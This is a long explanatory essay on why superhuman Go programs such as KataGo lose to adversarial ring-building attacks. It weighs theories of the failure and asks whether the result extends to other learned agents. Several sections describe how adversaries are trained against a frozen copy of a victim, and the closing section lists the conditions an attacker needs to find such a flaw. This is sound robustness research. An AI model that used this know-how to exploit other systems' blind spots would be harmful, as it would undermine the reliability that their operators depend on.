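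A network of limited size can't store all the right answers, and training determines which errors remain. Wu estimates that large rings of stones that are not already safe occur in fewer than 0.1% of ordinary games. He suggests that judging them correctly would take a more complex method, which would use more of the network's capacity and help in almost no games. Suppose such a method could change the result of at most one self-play game in 1,000, while the same capacity used elsewhere would win two more games in 1,000. Training for average strength would favour using the capacity elsewhere, even though judging rings correctly would be far more valuable against an adversary that builds one in every game.

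Nobody has measured how much ordinary strength a network of KataGo's size would have to give up to become ring-proof. The loss may be small. Within two months of adding ring positions to KataGo's training, Wu saw large improvements in how the network judged many of them, which suggests that a lack of examples mattered at least as much as a lack of capacity.

### How far away is an error on a 361-point board?

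The Hamming-distance theorem of Mahloujifar and colleagues is the easiest of the geometric theorems to apply to Go, because it counts changed entries and a board has 361 points. Suppose that each point is independently black, white or empty, and that a program misjudges 0.1% of all positions. Let f(x) be the smallest number of points that an attacker must change to turn position x into a misjudged one. Changing one point changes f by at most 1. McDiarmid's inequality applies to any such function of n independent entries. It states that the chance of f falling short of its average by b or more is at most exp(−2b²/n), and the same limit holds for exceeding the average by b or more. The distance then follows in three steps:

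1. In the error region f is zero, so it falls short of its average a by the whole of a. This happens for 0.1% of positions, so 0.001 ≤ exp(−2a²/361). The average distance a is therefore at most √(361 × ln(1,000)/2), or 35.3.
2. The chance that f exceeds its average by t or more is at most exp(−2t²/361), which is 1% when t = √(361 × ln(100)/2), or 28.8.
3. At least 99% of positions therefore have an error within 35.3 + 28.8 = 64.1 changes. Changes come in whole numbers, so 64 are enough.

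The general formula for product distributions, √(n × ln(1/(μγ))), gives almost the same answer, 64.5. The error rate makes little difference. With the three-step method, 57 changes are enough if the program misjudges 1% of positions, and 78 if it misjudges one in a million.

Sixty-four points are 18% of the board, which is not a small perturbation. The guaranteed distance becomes a small share of the input only when the input has many more dimensions than the board's 361.

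Go also breaks the theorem's assumptions:

- The points are not independent. Stones come in connected groups, and a group without liberties leaves the board. There are about 1.7 × 10^172 ways to fill the points with black, white or nothing, but only around 10^170 of them are legal.
- The theorem's attacker may add, remove or recolour any stone. A player can only add a stone of its own colour to an empty point or remove the victim's stones by capturing them, and the victim makes half the moves.
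- The stones on the board do not fully determine the right answer, which also depends on whose turn it is and on the earlier arrangements that superko forbids.
- The theorem counts every misjudgement as an error. An adversary profits only if the victim throws away a game it could have won, and if its search fails to prevent this.
- The 0.1% is a guess. Nobody can compute the right answer for most positions, so nobody knows how often KataGo is wrong. The rate would also depend on whether the positions came from self-play, human games or random arrangements.

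The calculation therefore gives no guarantee about real Go positions. Their nearest errors may be much closer than 64 points or much farther away.

### Tampering with a random process

Theorems about online tampering come closer to a game. In these theorems, a random process produces n values one after another, and each value may depend on the earlier ones. An attacker sees each value as it appears and may replace it, and the process continues from the replacement. Each replacement must be a value that the process could have produced at that step. The attacker wants the finished sequence to have some property that would occur with probability ε without tampering.

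Cryptographers study the same problem in coin-tossing protocols, in which n people each send one message and the messages together determine a random bit. An attacker who sees each message before delivery can nearly determine the bit by replacing about √n of them. The algorithm in *Can Adversarially Robust Learning Leverage Computational Hardness?* adapts this kind of attack so that it always pushes toward the outcome the attacker wants. It replaces a value when doing so raises the chance of success by a fixed amount, or when the original value would lower it.

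The algorithm of Etesami and colleagues instead goes by how much a value multiplies p, the chance of success if the rest of the process runs without interference. It replaces a value if the best alternative would multiply p by at least e^λ, for a chosen threshold λ, or if the original would divide p by at least as much. The proof keeps track of the logarithm of p:

1. It starts at ln ε and has to reach ln 1 = 0, so it must rise by ln(1/ε) in total.
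2. Each replacement adds at least λ compared with leaving the process alone.
3. Chance can lower it by at most λ²/2 per step on average.
4. The average number of replacements K therefore satisfies λK − nλ²/2 ≤ ln(1/ε). With the best choice of λ, this gives K ≤ √(2n × ln(1/ε)).

This ideal attacker knows p exactly and always succeeds. The practical version has to estimate p, gives up if p becomes too small, and can be made to succeed with any probability below 1.

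The theorem does apply to Go in one case, when the victim is deterministic and the attacker has a copy of it. Suppose another player, who varies its moves at random, beats the victim in one game out of 1,000. The random process is then the sequence of that player's 150 or so moves, since they determine the victim's replies. An attacker who can replace some of these moves can win practically every game by changing about 46 of the 150 on average. It replaces a move whenever a different one would multiply the chance of winning by about 1.35, or when the chosen move would cut that chance by about a quarter. For the same case, the bound in the additive attack's theorem is more than 56,000 changes, which is no restriction in a game of 150 moves.

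A small number of changes is not much of an advantage in Go, because an adversary chooses all of its own moves anyway. Against a deterministic victim, it could replay a won game move by move. The limit on running time is more useful, because it implies that an attacker who can already win occasionally can efficiently learn to win nearly always. It doesn't help an attacker whose chance of winning is 10^−50. This fits what Wang and colleagues found, since their untrained adversary never beat KataGo and had to start with weaker victims.

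The argument breaks down if the victim makes random choices, because the theorem then lets the attacker change those choices too. Suppose a perfect player with the winning colour uses a random number to decide whether to resign, and does so in one game out of 1,000. The theorem's attacker wins by replacing that number, but a real opponent can never win more than 0.1% of the games.

### One or two irrelevant stones

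Lan and colleagues looked for errors close to positions from real games. They added one or two meaningless stones, usually inside territory that already belonged to one side, and checked whether this changed a Go program's judgement. They counted a stone as meaningless if it changed its owner's winning chances by no more than ten percentage points compared with passing. As the referee, they used KataGo's strongest network of the time with 800 visits, and they gave it the best move from the original position as a hint.

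The search for such positions started at the end of each game and worked backwards. Once a move was found to gain something, the search didn't test it at earlier positions, because it would probably have gained something there too. A quick comparison with the original position ruled out more than 99% of the remaining candidates before the referee's slow check.

The table shows the results for KataGo on 19 games that AlphaGo Zero played against itself. A game counts if the method found at least one position where the error changed the winning chances by 50 percentage points or more.

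| KataGo's search steps per move | Games with a badly wrong evaluation | Games with a badly wrong move |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no search) | 100% | 100% |
| 10 | 95% | 100% |
| 25 | 89% | 100% |
| 50 | 58% | 68% |

(The paper's abstract gives 58% for the wrong moves.) Three other programs, tested without search, failed about as often as KataGo's network.

Three amateur players checked 100 of the examples. They quickly agreed in 90% of cases that the added stones were meaningless. Once they had seen the right move, they recognized all of the network's wrong moves as losing when it had played without search. They recognized only 70% when it had used search, because the remaining errors were subtler.

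These results show that some errors lie only one or two stones from ordinary positions, much closer than the theorem's 64 points. They don't show that most positions have such an error, because each game offered about 600,000 altered positions on average and a single failure among them was enough to count the whole game. The tests also used only 50 search steps, fewer than the 128 visits above which Wang and colleagues consider the 2022 KataGo superhuman.

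Part of the weakness arose because the added stones appeared in the game record as the latest moves, which the networks weighted too heavily. When Lan and colleagues averaged the network's policy with its policy for a reordered version of the record, the success rate of one-stone attacks on its moves fell from 84% to 58%.

One-sided games were harder to attack. When a strong version of KataGo had played a much weaker one, no single added stone produced a badly wrong move in any of 20 games. The cyclic attack works in such games, since KataGo is far ahead until it loses the ring, so the two kinds of error may have different causes. Lan and colleagues could not steer a program into the positions they had found, and left this as an open problem.

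### Does seeing more of the opponent make a victim weaker?

Gleave and colleagues studied simulated contests between robots in which attackers could act but not directly alter their victims' inputs. The victims had trained by self-play for at least 680 million time steps, while the adversaries trained for 20 million, less than 3% as long. In one game, a humanoid runner has to get past a blocker. The adversarial blocker never stood up. It lay contorted on the ground, and the runner fell over without any contact. This blocker won 86% of matches, compared with 47% for a normal one.

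Gleave and colleagues then replaced the runner's view of its opponent with a fixed, typical starting position. The "blind" runner won 99% of contests against the adversary, so the adversary had been winning by influencing what the runner saw. But the same information helped the runner against a normal blocker, and without it the runner's losses rose from 47% to 78%. Retraining produced a similar trade-off. A runner that practised against both the adversary and a normal blocker lost only about 10% of contests to that adversary, but its losses to the normal blocker rose from 48% to 57%.

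Gleave and colleagues tested whether dimension matters by comparing two versions of sumo wrestling. A victim with a humanoid body observes 24 numbers about the positions of its opponent's joints, and one with a four-legged "ant" body observes 15. The adversaries won far more often in the humanoid version. The researchers take this as evidence that victims are more vulnerable when the adversary controls more of what they observe.

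The comparison is weak evidence for a theory about high dimensions. The robots differ in more than their number of joints, and one with two legs is easier to topple than one with four. Both dimensions are also tiny. In the linear model of Goodfellow and colleagues, the attacker's advantage over chance grows with the square root of the dimension, so going from 15 to 24 dimensions would increase it by only about a quarter.

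*Observed Adversaries in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Lim and Soh, 2022) later found the same kind of weakness in robots with only 12 input dimensions. The robots were trained to carry two boxes to a cart while a simulated person walked about on the other side of a road, unable to cross it or get in the way. Their input was the positions of the two agents, the boxes and the cart, and the number of boxes each agent held. Robots that had trained beside a random walker reached almost the maximum score of 6. When the person instead learned to disrupt them, some robots froze on seeing the person loiter near the edge of the map, and average scores fell by up to 126%, to below zero.

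Lim and Soh then trained robots beside a person who kept walking in one direction for a while before turning, and so covered much more of the map. The adversaries no longer had any clear effect, and every average score was at least 5.27. The number of dimensions had not changed, so in this small task the robots' vulnerability depended on whether they had seen people in those places during training. Training on every situation that might arise is much harder in a game as large as Go.

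### How hard is perfect play?

Perfect play exists, but a program may be unable to compute it. Robson (1983) proved in *The Complexity of Go* that deciding who wins from a given position is EXPTIME-complete when the board can be any size and the basic ko rule applies. That rule only forbids a player from immediately recreating the previous board position. EXPTIME-complete problems are among the hardest that a computer can solve in exponential time, and no algorithm can solve them in polynomial time. A program whose thinking time grows only polynomially with the size of the board must therefore misjudge some positions.

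This proves unconditionally that errors exist in both hand-written and learned programs, but it does not prove the other claims about exploitability. The proof uses specially constructed positions on ever larger boards. For the 19-by-19 board alone, a large enough table would contain every answer. A strong player also needs the right move only in positions that can arise from its own play, and Robson's positions may never arise that way. The theorem does not cover the superko rule that KataGo's attackers used.

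*Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning with Self-Play* (Bai, Jin and Yu, 2020) proves that an algorithm can learn a nearly minimax strategy, and therefore a nearly unexploitable one, through self-play. The algorithm is tabular, meaning that it keeps separate estimates for every state. In a game with S states where the players have A and B possible actions, the number of games it needs grows in proportion to S × (A + B), apart from factors that depend on the length of the game and the desired precision.

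Go is far too large for this to be feasible. *Responsible Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior* (2023) gives the game roughly 10^170 board states, and each player has 361 points and a pass to choose from, so S × (A + B) is about 10^173. KataGo trained on far fewer games, 57 million.

The same paper by Bai, Jin and Yu contains a hardness result that applies to attackers. If an opponent's moves may depend on the whole history of the game, learning a best response can be as hard as learning parity with noise. In that problem, a learner must find which bits of a string are being added, from sometimes incorrect reports of whether the sum is odd or even. Nobody knows a polynomial-time method for it. *Learning Markov Games with Adversarial Opponents* (Liu, Wang and Jin, 2022) proved that, against a changing opponent, learning to do as well as the best fixed strategy in hindsight can take exponentially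 many games, even with unlimited computation.

Both results concern how hard it is to exploit an opponent. A player who only wants to be safe doesn't have to solve either problem, because a minimax strategy is safe against every opponent, including one that adapts. In the worst case, a player can have a flaw that no efficient adversary could learn to exploit. The attacks on KataGo show that an efficient adversary could learn to exploit its flaws.

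### A nearly unexploitable poker strategy

Heads-up limit Texas hold'em, a two-player form of poker with fixed bet sizes, has about 10^14 decision points. Bowling, Burch and colleagues nevertheless computed a strategy for it in *Heads-up Limit Hold'em Poker Is Solved* (2015). Even against the opposing strategy that wins the most against it, theirs loses less than a thousandth of a big blind (the larger of the two forced bets) per game.

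Their program improved by playing against itself. At every decision point it kept a record of regret for each action, meaning how much better it would have done so far by always choosing that action there. It then chose actions with high regret more often. The guarantee comes from a short calculation. Let u(x, y) be the first player's average winnings when the players use strategies x and y, let x̄ and ȳ be their average strategies over all rounds, and let w be the first player's average winnings over those rounds. Suppose neither player could have gained more than ε per round by using a single fixed strategy throughout. Then:

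1. No strategy of the first player earns more than w + ε against ȳ. The first player can secure the value of the game, v*, against anyone, so v* ≤ w + ε.
2. No strategy of the second player holds x̄ below w − ε.
3. The exploitability of x̄ is v* minus the worst result for x̄, which is at most (w + ε) − (w − ε) = 2ε.

As the regrets shrink, the average strategy approaches minimax play. This guarantee does not apply to the latest strategy, which may keep cycling in a game like rock-paper-scissors.

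This result refutes the idea that self-play in a very large game must leave large exploitable flaws, but it doesn't settle the question for neural networks. The poker program stored separate numbers for each decision point, merging only hands that were identical except for swapped suits, so improving one entry never damaged another. A Go program can't store a table with 10^170 entries, so its network has to use the same parameters for rare ring-shaped groups and for the ordinary groups that fill its training games.

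## Which theory explains the Go exploits?

David Wu, KataGo's developer, has proposed an explanation of the cyclic attack that is specific to Go. He thinks the network estimates a group's strength by passing running totals of its liberties or eyes from stone to stone. This works for groups that branch like a tree, but in a group that forms a ring, the totals keep circulating and the network counts the same liberties or eyes again.

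### Counting around a ring

In a convolutional network, each layer lets a point on the board combine information only from itself and its immediate neighbours, so information from farther away has to travel through many layers. A simple way to count liberties under this limit is for every stone to take the total arriving from one side, add its own liberties and pass the result on to the other side. Let l_i be the number of liberties next to the i-th stone in a chain, and let L_i and R_i be the totals that have arrived from its left and right. Each layer replaces these totals with

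L_i = l_(i−1) + L_(i−1) and R_i = l_(i+1) + R_(i+1),

and the stone's estimate for the whole group is l_i + L_i + R_i.

Suppose eight stones form a chain with three liberties, each next to a different stone. After seven layers every stone has the correct total of three, and the total stays at three because nothing arrives from beyond the ends. Now suppose the eight stones form a ring around a single point, which we can leave out of the count, with the same three liberties on the outside. After eight layers, a stone with no liberty of its own has received all three liberties from both directions, so its count is six. After 16 layers the count is 12, and after 24 it is 18. The count grows more slowly in a larger ring, but in a ring of 30 stones it would still reach about 2.7 times the true number after 40 layers.

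Wu compares this to a common programming mistake, in which a program that explores connected points doesn't record which ones it has already visited. Such a program works on trees but fails on loops. To count a ring's liberties correctly, a network would have to keep track of where each liberty in a total came from. Wu doesn't expect errors on small rings, such as the stones around a one-point eye, because a few layers can recognize the whole shape and such rings are extremely common.

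The same double counting could happen with eyes, and Wu advises researchers to look for it there first. Liberty counts are hard to interpret because strong players care about how many moves a capture would take, which can be more than the number of liberties. For example, a group with two liberties takes three moves to capture if one liberty is an eye and the attacker needs a preparatory move before filling the other. Eyes are simpler because the network only has to count to two, and a group with two eyes lives whatever surrounds it. If the network counts a ring's only eye twice, it should rate the ring as permanently safe. That would fit KataGo's win estimates of above 99% in games it was about to lose.

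In 2023 Wu was more than 70% confident that a convolutional design and a shortage of examples are the main causes, even if some details of this account are wrong.

### Evidence for and against double counting

Wu took positions that KataGo misjudged and edited them so that the ring no longer closed but the group inside it stayed surrounded. KataGo no longer misjudged them. It made no difference whether the ring's liberties lay outside it or between the ring and the inner group. Wu also gave ring positions to the networks of Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and MiniGo, which is another independent copy of AlphaZero. All three made the same large error.

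There is also evidence for the shortage of examples as an explanation. Wu estimates that large, unsafe rings occur in fewer than 0.1% of games, partly because a notable case appears in professional Go only every few years and makes the news. In a forum thread titled *Ars Technica article about go*, Wu adds that the simple count is often right about a ring by luck. Many rings really are alive, because the loop can make eyes count that would normally be worthless. Even 0.1% of KataGo's 57 million training games would be 57,000 games, so the network may have seen many rings, but few where the shortcut failed. The network improved quickly once a few tenths of a percent of self-play games began from ring positions, which Wu takes as a sign that such positions had been much rarer than that before.

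Only one published experiment has looked for the error inside the network. Wang and colleagues made pairs of nearly identical positions, one with a closed ring and one without. The positions in each pair differed only in the swapped colours of one or two stones, or in one stone moved by one space, and had the same winner and best move. At the 26th layer, two or three of the network's 256 channels (separate maps of the board) responded very differently to the two positions. The same channels changed when KataGo trained on ring positions. These channels did not respond unusually when the researchers altered a stone in a ring that was already broken.

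This experiment shows where the network's response to rings appears, but not that the network counts anything twice. A network that had learned a crude rule such as "closed rings are safe" could produce the same result. The changes from the special training also begin several layers earlier, so the 26th layer may show only a consequence of the error. To test Wu's account directly, researchers could look for an internal count that keeps rising from layer to layer on a ring but levels off on a chain.

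Two observations do not fit the simplest version of the account. First, KataGo misjudged at least one ring with a stone missing, where a total could not travel all the way round. The owner could usually fill such a gap, so the network may treat the stones as connected. Second, partway through its training, the cyclic adversary could beat KataGo when KataGo played without search, and it did so by capturing large groups that were mostly not rings. KataGo failed to detect that these groups were running out of liberties and sometimes filled one of the last two itself. The network therefore seems to judge large groups poorly in general, and the error may be hardest for search to correct when the group is a ring.

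### Convolution, self-play and rules that rarely matter

The evidence so far weighs against the convolutional part of Wu's account. Some of the researchers behind the attack trained convolutional networks whose layers covered larger neighbourhoods, and the flaw remained. That test was inconclusive because the networks learned from old KataGo games instead of playing their own. Tseng and colleagues provided better evidence by training a vision transformer through self-play. A transformer doesn't need to pass totals from stone to stone, but theirs still misjudged rings. Wu had said beforehand that the result could go either way.

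In the comments on *Beyond the Board*, a post about the later attacks, Gwern conceded that an earlier guess blaming convolutions looked wrong, but still wondered whether the original attack was partly due to them, since the attack on the transformer looked different. Wu replied that the transformer attack was also cyclic. Rings differ in their size, their eyes and liberties, the state of the group inside and whether they are racing an outside group, so the number of possible situations is enormous. An adversary stops exploring once it finds a variant that works, so which one it finds is largely arbitrary.

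Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play instead. A program that plays only against itself meets an opponent with the same blind spots. If both sides rate a ring as safe, neither tends to attack it, and the games produce no evidence that the rating is wrong. This fits well with the rest of Wu's account, in which the network's errors come from an easy shortcut, because self-play explains why training doesn't correct them.

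However, lack of variety cannot be the whole explanation. Over the nine rounds of attack and defence, the victim practised against ring-building adversaries and still lost to new variants. Each new victim still beat the earlier adversaries, so the defences accumulated but did not generalize. The victims therefore did not fall into the endless cycle one commenter had imagined, in which a network learns to defend against rings in one corner and forgets this while learning about another. Tseng and colleagues also point out that the earlier hybrid of the convolutional and transformer designs learned from other players' games, not its own, and was also vulnerable. But some of those games came from convolutional programs, so the hybrid could have inherited their weaknesses.

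The gift attack does not involve rings, but it may have a similar cause. Wu found that switching to a different version of the superko rule did not change the network's predictions for these positions, even though the rule decided the outcome. In nearly all positions, the version of superko makes no difference. The shape the gift adversary builds also occurs in ordinary games, where the stones are usually played in a different order and the gift is harmless. The network seems to have learned that the shape is harmless without learning the exception.

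### Nim and legal chess moves

AlphaZero-style learners can also fail at a game with very few positions. In Nim, players take turns removing any number of counters from one heap, and whoever takes the last counter wins. A player can work out who is winning by writing the heap sizes in binary and counting the ones in each column. The player to move loses against correct play exactly when every column has an even number of ones. With heaps of 3, 4 and 5 (011, 100 and 101), only the middle column has an odd number. Taking two counters from the heap of 3 makes every column even, which leaves the opponent in a losing position.

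In *Impartial Games*, Zhou and Riis (2022) trained an AlphaZero-style program on Nim. The table shows how often its value network correctly identified the winner.

| Heaps | Possible positions | Correct evaluations |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3,840 | about 90% |
| 6 | 46,080 | above 60% |
| 7 | 645,120 | about 50%, no better than guessing |

With seven heaps, the policy network was also hardly better than random at choosing a winning move.

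The obstacle in Nim is parity, meaning whether a number is odd or even. If one relevant bit is hidden, the remaining bits reveal nothing about the parity of the whole, so a network can't start with a rough rule and refine it. Self-play makes this worse because it labels positions by the results of games between weak players. Zhou and Riis contrast Nim with Go, where part of the board usually gives some indication of who is winning.

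KataGo therefore fails in a different way, because it has learned a rule that is right nearly all the time, whereas the Nim program learned almost nothing useful about seven heaps. But a single stone can decide whether a ring closes, just as one counter can reverse the parity. Nim also shows that self-play can leave gross errors in a game with fewer than a million positions, so such errors don't require a huge space. The Nim networks were small and searched at most 100 positions per move, so a larger system might do better.

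Zhou and Riis distinguish a champion, which gets the best result from the normal starting position, from an expert, which plays correctly in every legal position. A champion can win without expert knowledge if it can keep the game in familiar positions. KataGo was close to a champion against ordinary opponents, but it could not stop the cyclic adversary from steering the game into unfamiliar positions.

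A study of chess suggests that such gaps do not require self-play. In *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, Balogh and Jelasity (2026) trained 24 language-model-style networks to continue lists of chess moves. The networks used no search and learned from human games, chess-engine games or random legal games. An adversary then played against each network, always choosing the legal move most likely to draw an illegal reply.

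None of the networks had fully learned the rules. Those trained on the largest collections predicted legal moves at least 99.75% of the time on test games. But the adversary forced a network trained on 16 million human games into an illegal move in about 39% of games, even when play began with openings from the training data. The figure rose to 67% when games began with 20 random moves, and to 86% with 60. The network had seemed reliable mainly because it tended to stay in familiar positions.

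More data of the same kind helped, but greater variety alone did not. The adversary succeeded 97% of the time against a network trained in the same way on 10 million random games, which contain far stranger positions than human games do. An illegal move is a different kind of failure from a misjudged ring, so the study provides little direct evidence about Go, but it does weaken the case for blaming self-play alone.

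### Why deeper search does not save the ring

Search corrects a network's error only when it reaches positions that the network evaluates more accurately than the current one. In a cyclic attack, the network's estimate stays wrong until shortly before the ring is captured, so every branch that stops earlier is scored as a win. Moves that save the ring therefore score little better than moves that don't.

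This can change very slowly under KataGo's search formula. If all moves seem equally good, the formula spreads visits roughly in proportion to the policy's probabilities. Suppose that capturing the ring takes four moves by the adversary, and the policy gives each a probability of 1%. That line receives about one visit in 100 million, even if the policy gives KataGo's own replies a probability of 100%. The search has to reach the capture before it can revise its estimates.

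The amount of search KataGo needs therefore depends heavily on the depth of the trap. Wang and colleagues examined six positions in which KataGo lost the ring three moves after its last chance to save it. With 500,000 visits, KataGo found the right move in five of them, and the sixth took 2.5 million. The final adversary's traps were longer, and some worked even when KataGo used a billion visits. The gift attack takes only two or three moves, which explains why search overcomes it more easily. Wu rejects Gwern's suggestion that this attack works by placing the disaster too many moves ahead for the network to predict, because both the policy and the value are wrong about a very short sequence.

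More search can even make KataGo's choice worse. *Analysing KataGo* (Husna and Müller, 2025) tested it on endgame puzzles that divide into small, separate areas, which lets an exact solver find the correct moves. On 22 hard puzzles, a strong KataGo network chose a correct move 58% of the time without search and 74% with 100 visits. As the number of visits doubled repeatedly from 100 to 102,400, the success rate rose at first and then fell.

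In one puzzle, KataGo found a winning move after about 1,600 visits but switched to a losing one when it searched longer. It gave winning and losing moves similarly high chances of success, so its evaluations could not reliably guide further search. In another, KataGo rated every move as probably losing, including the only winning one, and after 25,600 visits it spent nearly all its search on a losing move. These puzzles contain no cyclic attacks, and White wins them by only half a point with perfect play, so they require more precision than saving a large ring. They also show that search depends on the network's evaluations, in positions where the right answer is known.

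### What concentration of measure predicts for Go

The concentration theorems imply that almost every input is fairly close to an error, but their assumptions fail for Go. If those assumptions held approximately, the theory would predict that errors remain after a repair, because even a much lower error rate barely increases the distance to the nearest error. That prediction matches the failure of the three defences.

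The prediction is too general to explain much else. It would hold even if KataGo's errors were scattered at random and had nothing to do with rings. The theory doesn't explain why adversaries trained against different programs keep finding the same shape, why people can learn the attack, or why cutting the ring removes the error. It also doesn't distinguish errors that survive deep search from those that search soon corrects.

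In an online discussion of the cyclic attack, one commenter called the concentric-spheres result irrelevant, without giving a reason. Comparing the two problems supports this view. The spheres theorem gives the distance to the nearest error, while an adversary in Go has to steer an uncooperative opponent through more than 100 moves to a particular kind of error. The commenter thought a paper about attacks on a fixed policy was more relevant, but noted that search changes the policy during play.

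### How far the fragile-feature theory fits

The fragile-feature theory comes closer to explaining the exploits. A large running total of liberties or eyes is a useful feature in the sense of Ilyas and colleagues, because groups with a large total usually survive. Training rewards the network for using this feature, and an adversary wins by creating a position in which it is misleading. This explains why the adversary does not need to play well, and why programs trained separately on similar games share the flaw. It also suggests why the flaw persists after repairs, since the feature still predicts the winner in ordinary games.

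The formal definition of a useful non-robust feature doesn't apply to Go, because it requires the feature to fail under a small perturbation from an allowed set, and a game has no such set. Wang and colleagues made pairs of positions that differ by only a stone or two, but no player can swap a stone's colour. One could instead allow every change that an opponent can make through legal moves, but then any feature that is wrong in some reachable position could count as non-robust, and the term would mean little more than "imperfect".

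The theory also predicts a different kind of attack from the one found in Go. Fragile features in photographs are patterns that people do not notice, and attackers can usually reverse them with a short calculation. The Go attack relies on a large ring of stones that people can see and learn to exploit, and the adversary needed hundreds of GPU-days to learn it. Part of that computation was needed because the adversary had to play legal moves and had no access to the network's gradients. The misjudgement was easier to find than the attack. According to Wu, Go players had noticed errors on ring-shaped groups years before anyone trained a program to create them.

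Nobody has run a Go version of the mislabelled-picture experiment. A researcher could train a new network only on positions labelled with KataGo's mistaken evaluations and see whether it learns to evaluate ordinary positions. If it did, that would show that the errors contain useful information about the game.

### Are Go networks a thousand times too small?

Results on what robust learning requires suggest that the Go networks may be too small. Another commenter applied the law of robustness, under which a smooth fit to noisy data needs far more parameters than an ordinary fit. If Go is about as hard as ImageNet, and ImageNet needs around 100 billion parameters, then Go networks with about 0.1 billion are roughly a thousand times too small. A rough calculation from the law itself also suggests that they are too small. The law puts the required number of parameters at roughly the number of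 examples times the dimension. With just one position from each of KataGo's 57 million games and 361 numbers per position, that is about 21 billion, some 200 times the size of those networks.

This argument has two problems. First, the law covers only models that fit the noise in their training labels. KataGo's self-play keeps replacing old games with new ones, so a network of this size has little opportunity to memorize their results. Second, a steep function is a defect under the law, but the correct evaluation in Go is steep because one stone can change the winner. A very smooth evaluation would get such positions wrong. Nobody has trained a Go network with 100 billion parameters, so the argument has not been tested directly.

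Computational difficulty probably doesn't explain the exploits either. A short program can count a ring's liberties exactly, and a beginner can often see how to save the ring. Deciding whether a group will survive is harder in general, but the positions in which KataGo failed did not require exceptional skill.

The theorems about training examples fit the Go exploits better. They show that robust learning can take many more examples than ordinary learning. The number of possible ring fights is enormous, and each repair worked on familiar variants but failed on new ones, which is consistent with a shortage of examples. But the theorems concern Gaussian data and small perturbations, so they apply to Go only by analogy.

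### The theories and the six facts

In the table, "met" means that a theory gives some reason to expect the fact, "failed" that it gives reason to expect the opposite, and "silent" that it does neither. The last column combines the parts of Wu's account that the transformer test did not rule out with the lack of variety in self-play. In this combined account, the network learns an easy rule that is almost always right, and its training contains too few exceptions to correct it. The account has an advantage over the general theories because people developed it to explain these failures and already knew several of the facts. Its most specific claim, that the network counts around the ring more than once, has not been tested.

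| Fact | Concentration of measure | Fragile features | Cost results | Easy rule with rare exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The adversary uses only legal moves | Silent | Failed: the definition needs a small perturbation | Silent | Met: KataGo rates the ring as safe and helps to build it |
| Weak players win | Silent | Met | Silent | Met: the attack needs one trick, not general skill |
| Different programs share the flaw, and people can learn to exploit it | Silent | Met for the programs, failed for the people | Silent | Met: the same exceptions are rare for all of them, and rings are easy to recognize |
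| Cyclic attacks survive deep search, while others fade | Silent | Silent | Silent | Met: the ring's capture lies further ahead |
| Repairs fail against new variants | Met, but for errors of any kind | Met | Met, by analogy | Met: there are too many kinds of ring to cover |
| The cyclic attack was hard to find | Silent | Failed: attacks on fragile features are usually easy to find | Silent | Met: ordinary play seldom produces such rings |

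## Can the Go result be generalized to all learned agents?

*Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes* (Gleave, McLean and colleagues, 2023), by the researchers who broke KataGo, argues that the AlphaZero approach is "intrinsically vulnerable", that a capable system need not be robust, and that powerful future AI systems may also fail in surprising ways. In online discussions, one commenter called the flaw a curiosity at best, a weakness of one type of network that new training would almost certainly remove. Another urged great caution in applying the result to other AI systems, but thought it matched a pattern that may also be common in language models: a program learns something that usually works, and when it fails, the program doesn't notice and rethink as a person would.

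People generalize from Go using at least four arguments. They may appeal to a theorem about all learned systems, use KataGo as a counterexample, claim that other agents share the cause of KataGo's flaw, or argue that failure in Go, an easy case, is a bad sign for harder ones.

### A theorem about all learned systems

A proof that every learned agent is exploitable would apply to KataGo and to every learned program that nobody has attacked yet. The Go experiments could illustrate such a proof but would add nothing to it.

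Nobody has proved that all learned agents are exploitable, and without a further premise the claim is false. No opponent can exploit a program that has learned the correct move for every position in noughts and crosses. The limit hold'em strategy, learned through self-play, is nearly unexploitable. The premises of the existing theorems, such as evenly spread data or small perturbations, don't describe Go programs.

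Without a theorem, this argument generalizes from one game to all learned agents. The attacks on KataGo would have succeeded even if only AlphaZero-style programs, or only Go programs, had such flaws. Researchers have to attack agents that differ from KataGo to tell these possibilities apart.

### KataGo as a counterexample

KataGo refutes the general rule that any agent with superhuman average skill is also safe in the worst case. One exception is enough to refute such a rule, so the argument needs no assumptions about other agents. According to Gleave and colleagues, many people had expected adversarial weaknesses to disappear once systems became capable enough, which amounts to this rule when stated generally.

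Earlier attacks had not settled the question. Tseng and colleagues point out that the simulated robots attacked in 2019 performed below human level, so their weakness might have come from a lack of skill. Informed people also disagreed about Go. One of the researchers recalled that about half of those who commented on the project beforehand thought such a flaw extremely unlikely, while the other half thought flaws obviously existed and saw no point in demonstrating one.

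A defender of the rule could reply that KataGo was never really superhuman. In Scientific American's *Can AI Be Superhuman?* (July 2024), David Wu called strong Go programs "superhuman on average" but not "superhuman in the worst cases", and Gleave said the team had started to say "typically superhuman". This wording avoids the contradiction by giving up the rule. A rating measures a program's results against the opponents it has met, and doesn't limit how often the program can lose to someone who studies it.

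The counterexample does not refute weaker claims, such as the claim that more capable systems are usually harder to exploit. In Go, deeper search, which is one kind of extra capability, made most of the attacks less effective.

### What another agent would have to share

Gleave and colleagues based their claim about AlphaZero partly on two teams having found distinct exploits in two programs. The second team, at DeepMind, attacked a copy of AlphaZero. When a commenter asked how anyone knew the exploits were distinct, one of the researchers pointed out that a Go board in an early version of the DeepMind paper doesn't look like the result of capturing a ring. The commenter replied that the same version describes an error in evaluating passes at the end of the game, which sounds very much like the pass attack. If that is right, the second team may have found only the weakness that a simple rule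 can patch.

The stronger evidence is that several separately trained Go programs, including one with a transformer network, misjudge rings. This shows that the flaw is common among AlphaZero-style Go programs. For an agent in another domain to fail in the same way, the following would have to be true:

1. Its training contains few or no examples of some situation that an opponent can bring about.
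2. It has learned a shortcut that works in common cases and fails in that situation, and nothing else in the system, such as search, corrects the error in time.
3. The attacker has a fixed copy of the agent, or of something very similar.
4. The attacker can play against that copy a great many times.
5. The attacker can easily tell success from failure.

The first two conditions create the flaw, and the other three allow an adversary to find it. The attackers in Go had a sixth advantage, a series of weaker KataGo versions to train their adversary against.

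Training against a fixed copy of the victim mattered a great deal. An experienced Go player who had watched the adversary's games noted that it often gave up a winning position several times before it won. It had learned that this victim would not take advantage of its mistakes. Human players who use the attack usually close off every means of escape once they are winning, so their version should work better against an unfamiliar program.

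A defender can take away the attacker's advantages without repairing the flaw. Tseng and colleagues suggest updating the victim agent while adversaries are still learning to exploit it. The agent would still make errors, but they might change before an attacker could learn them.

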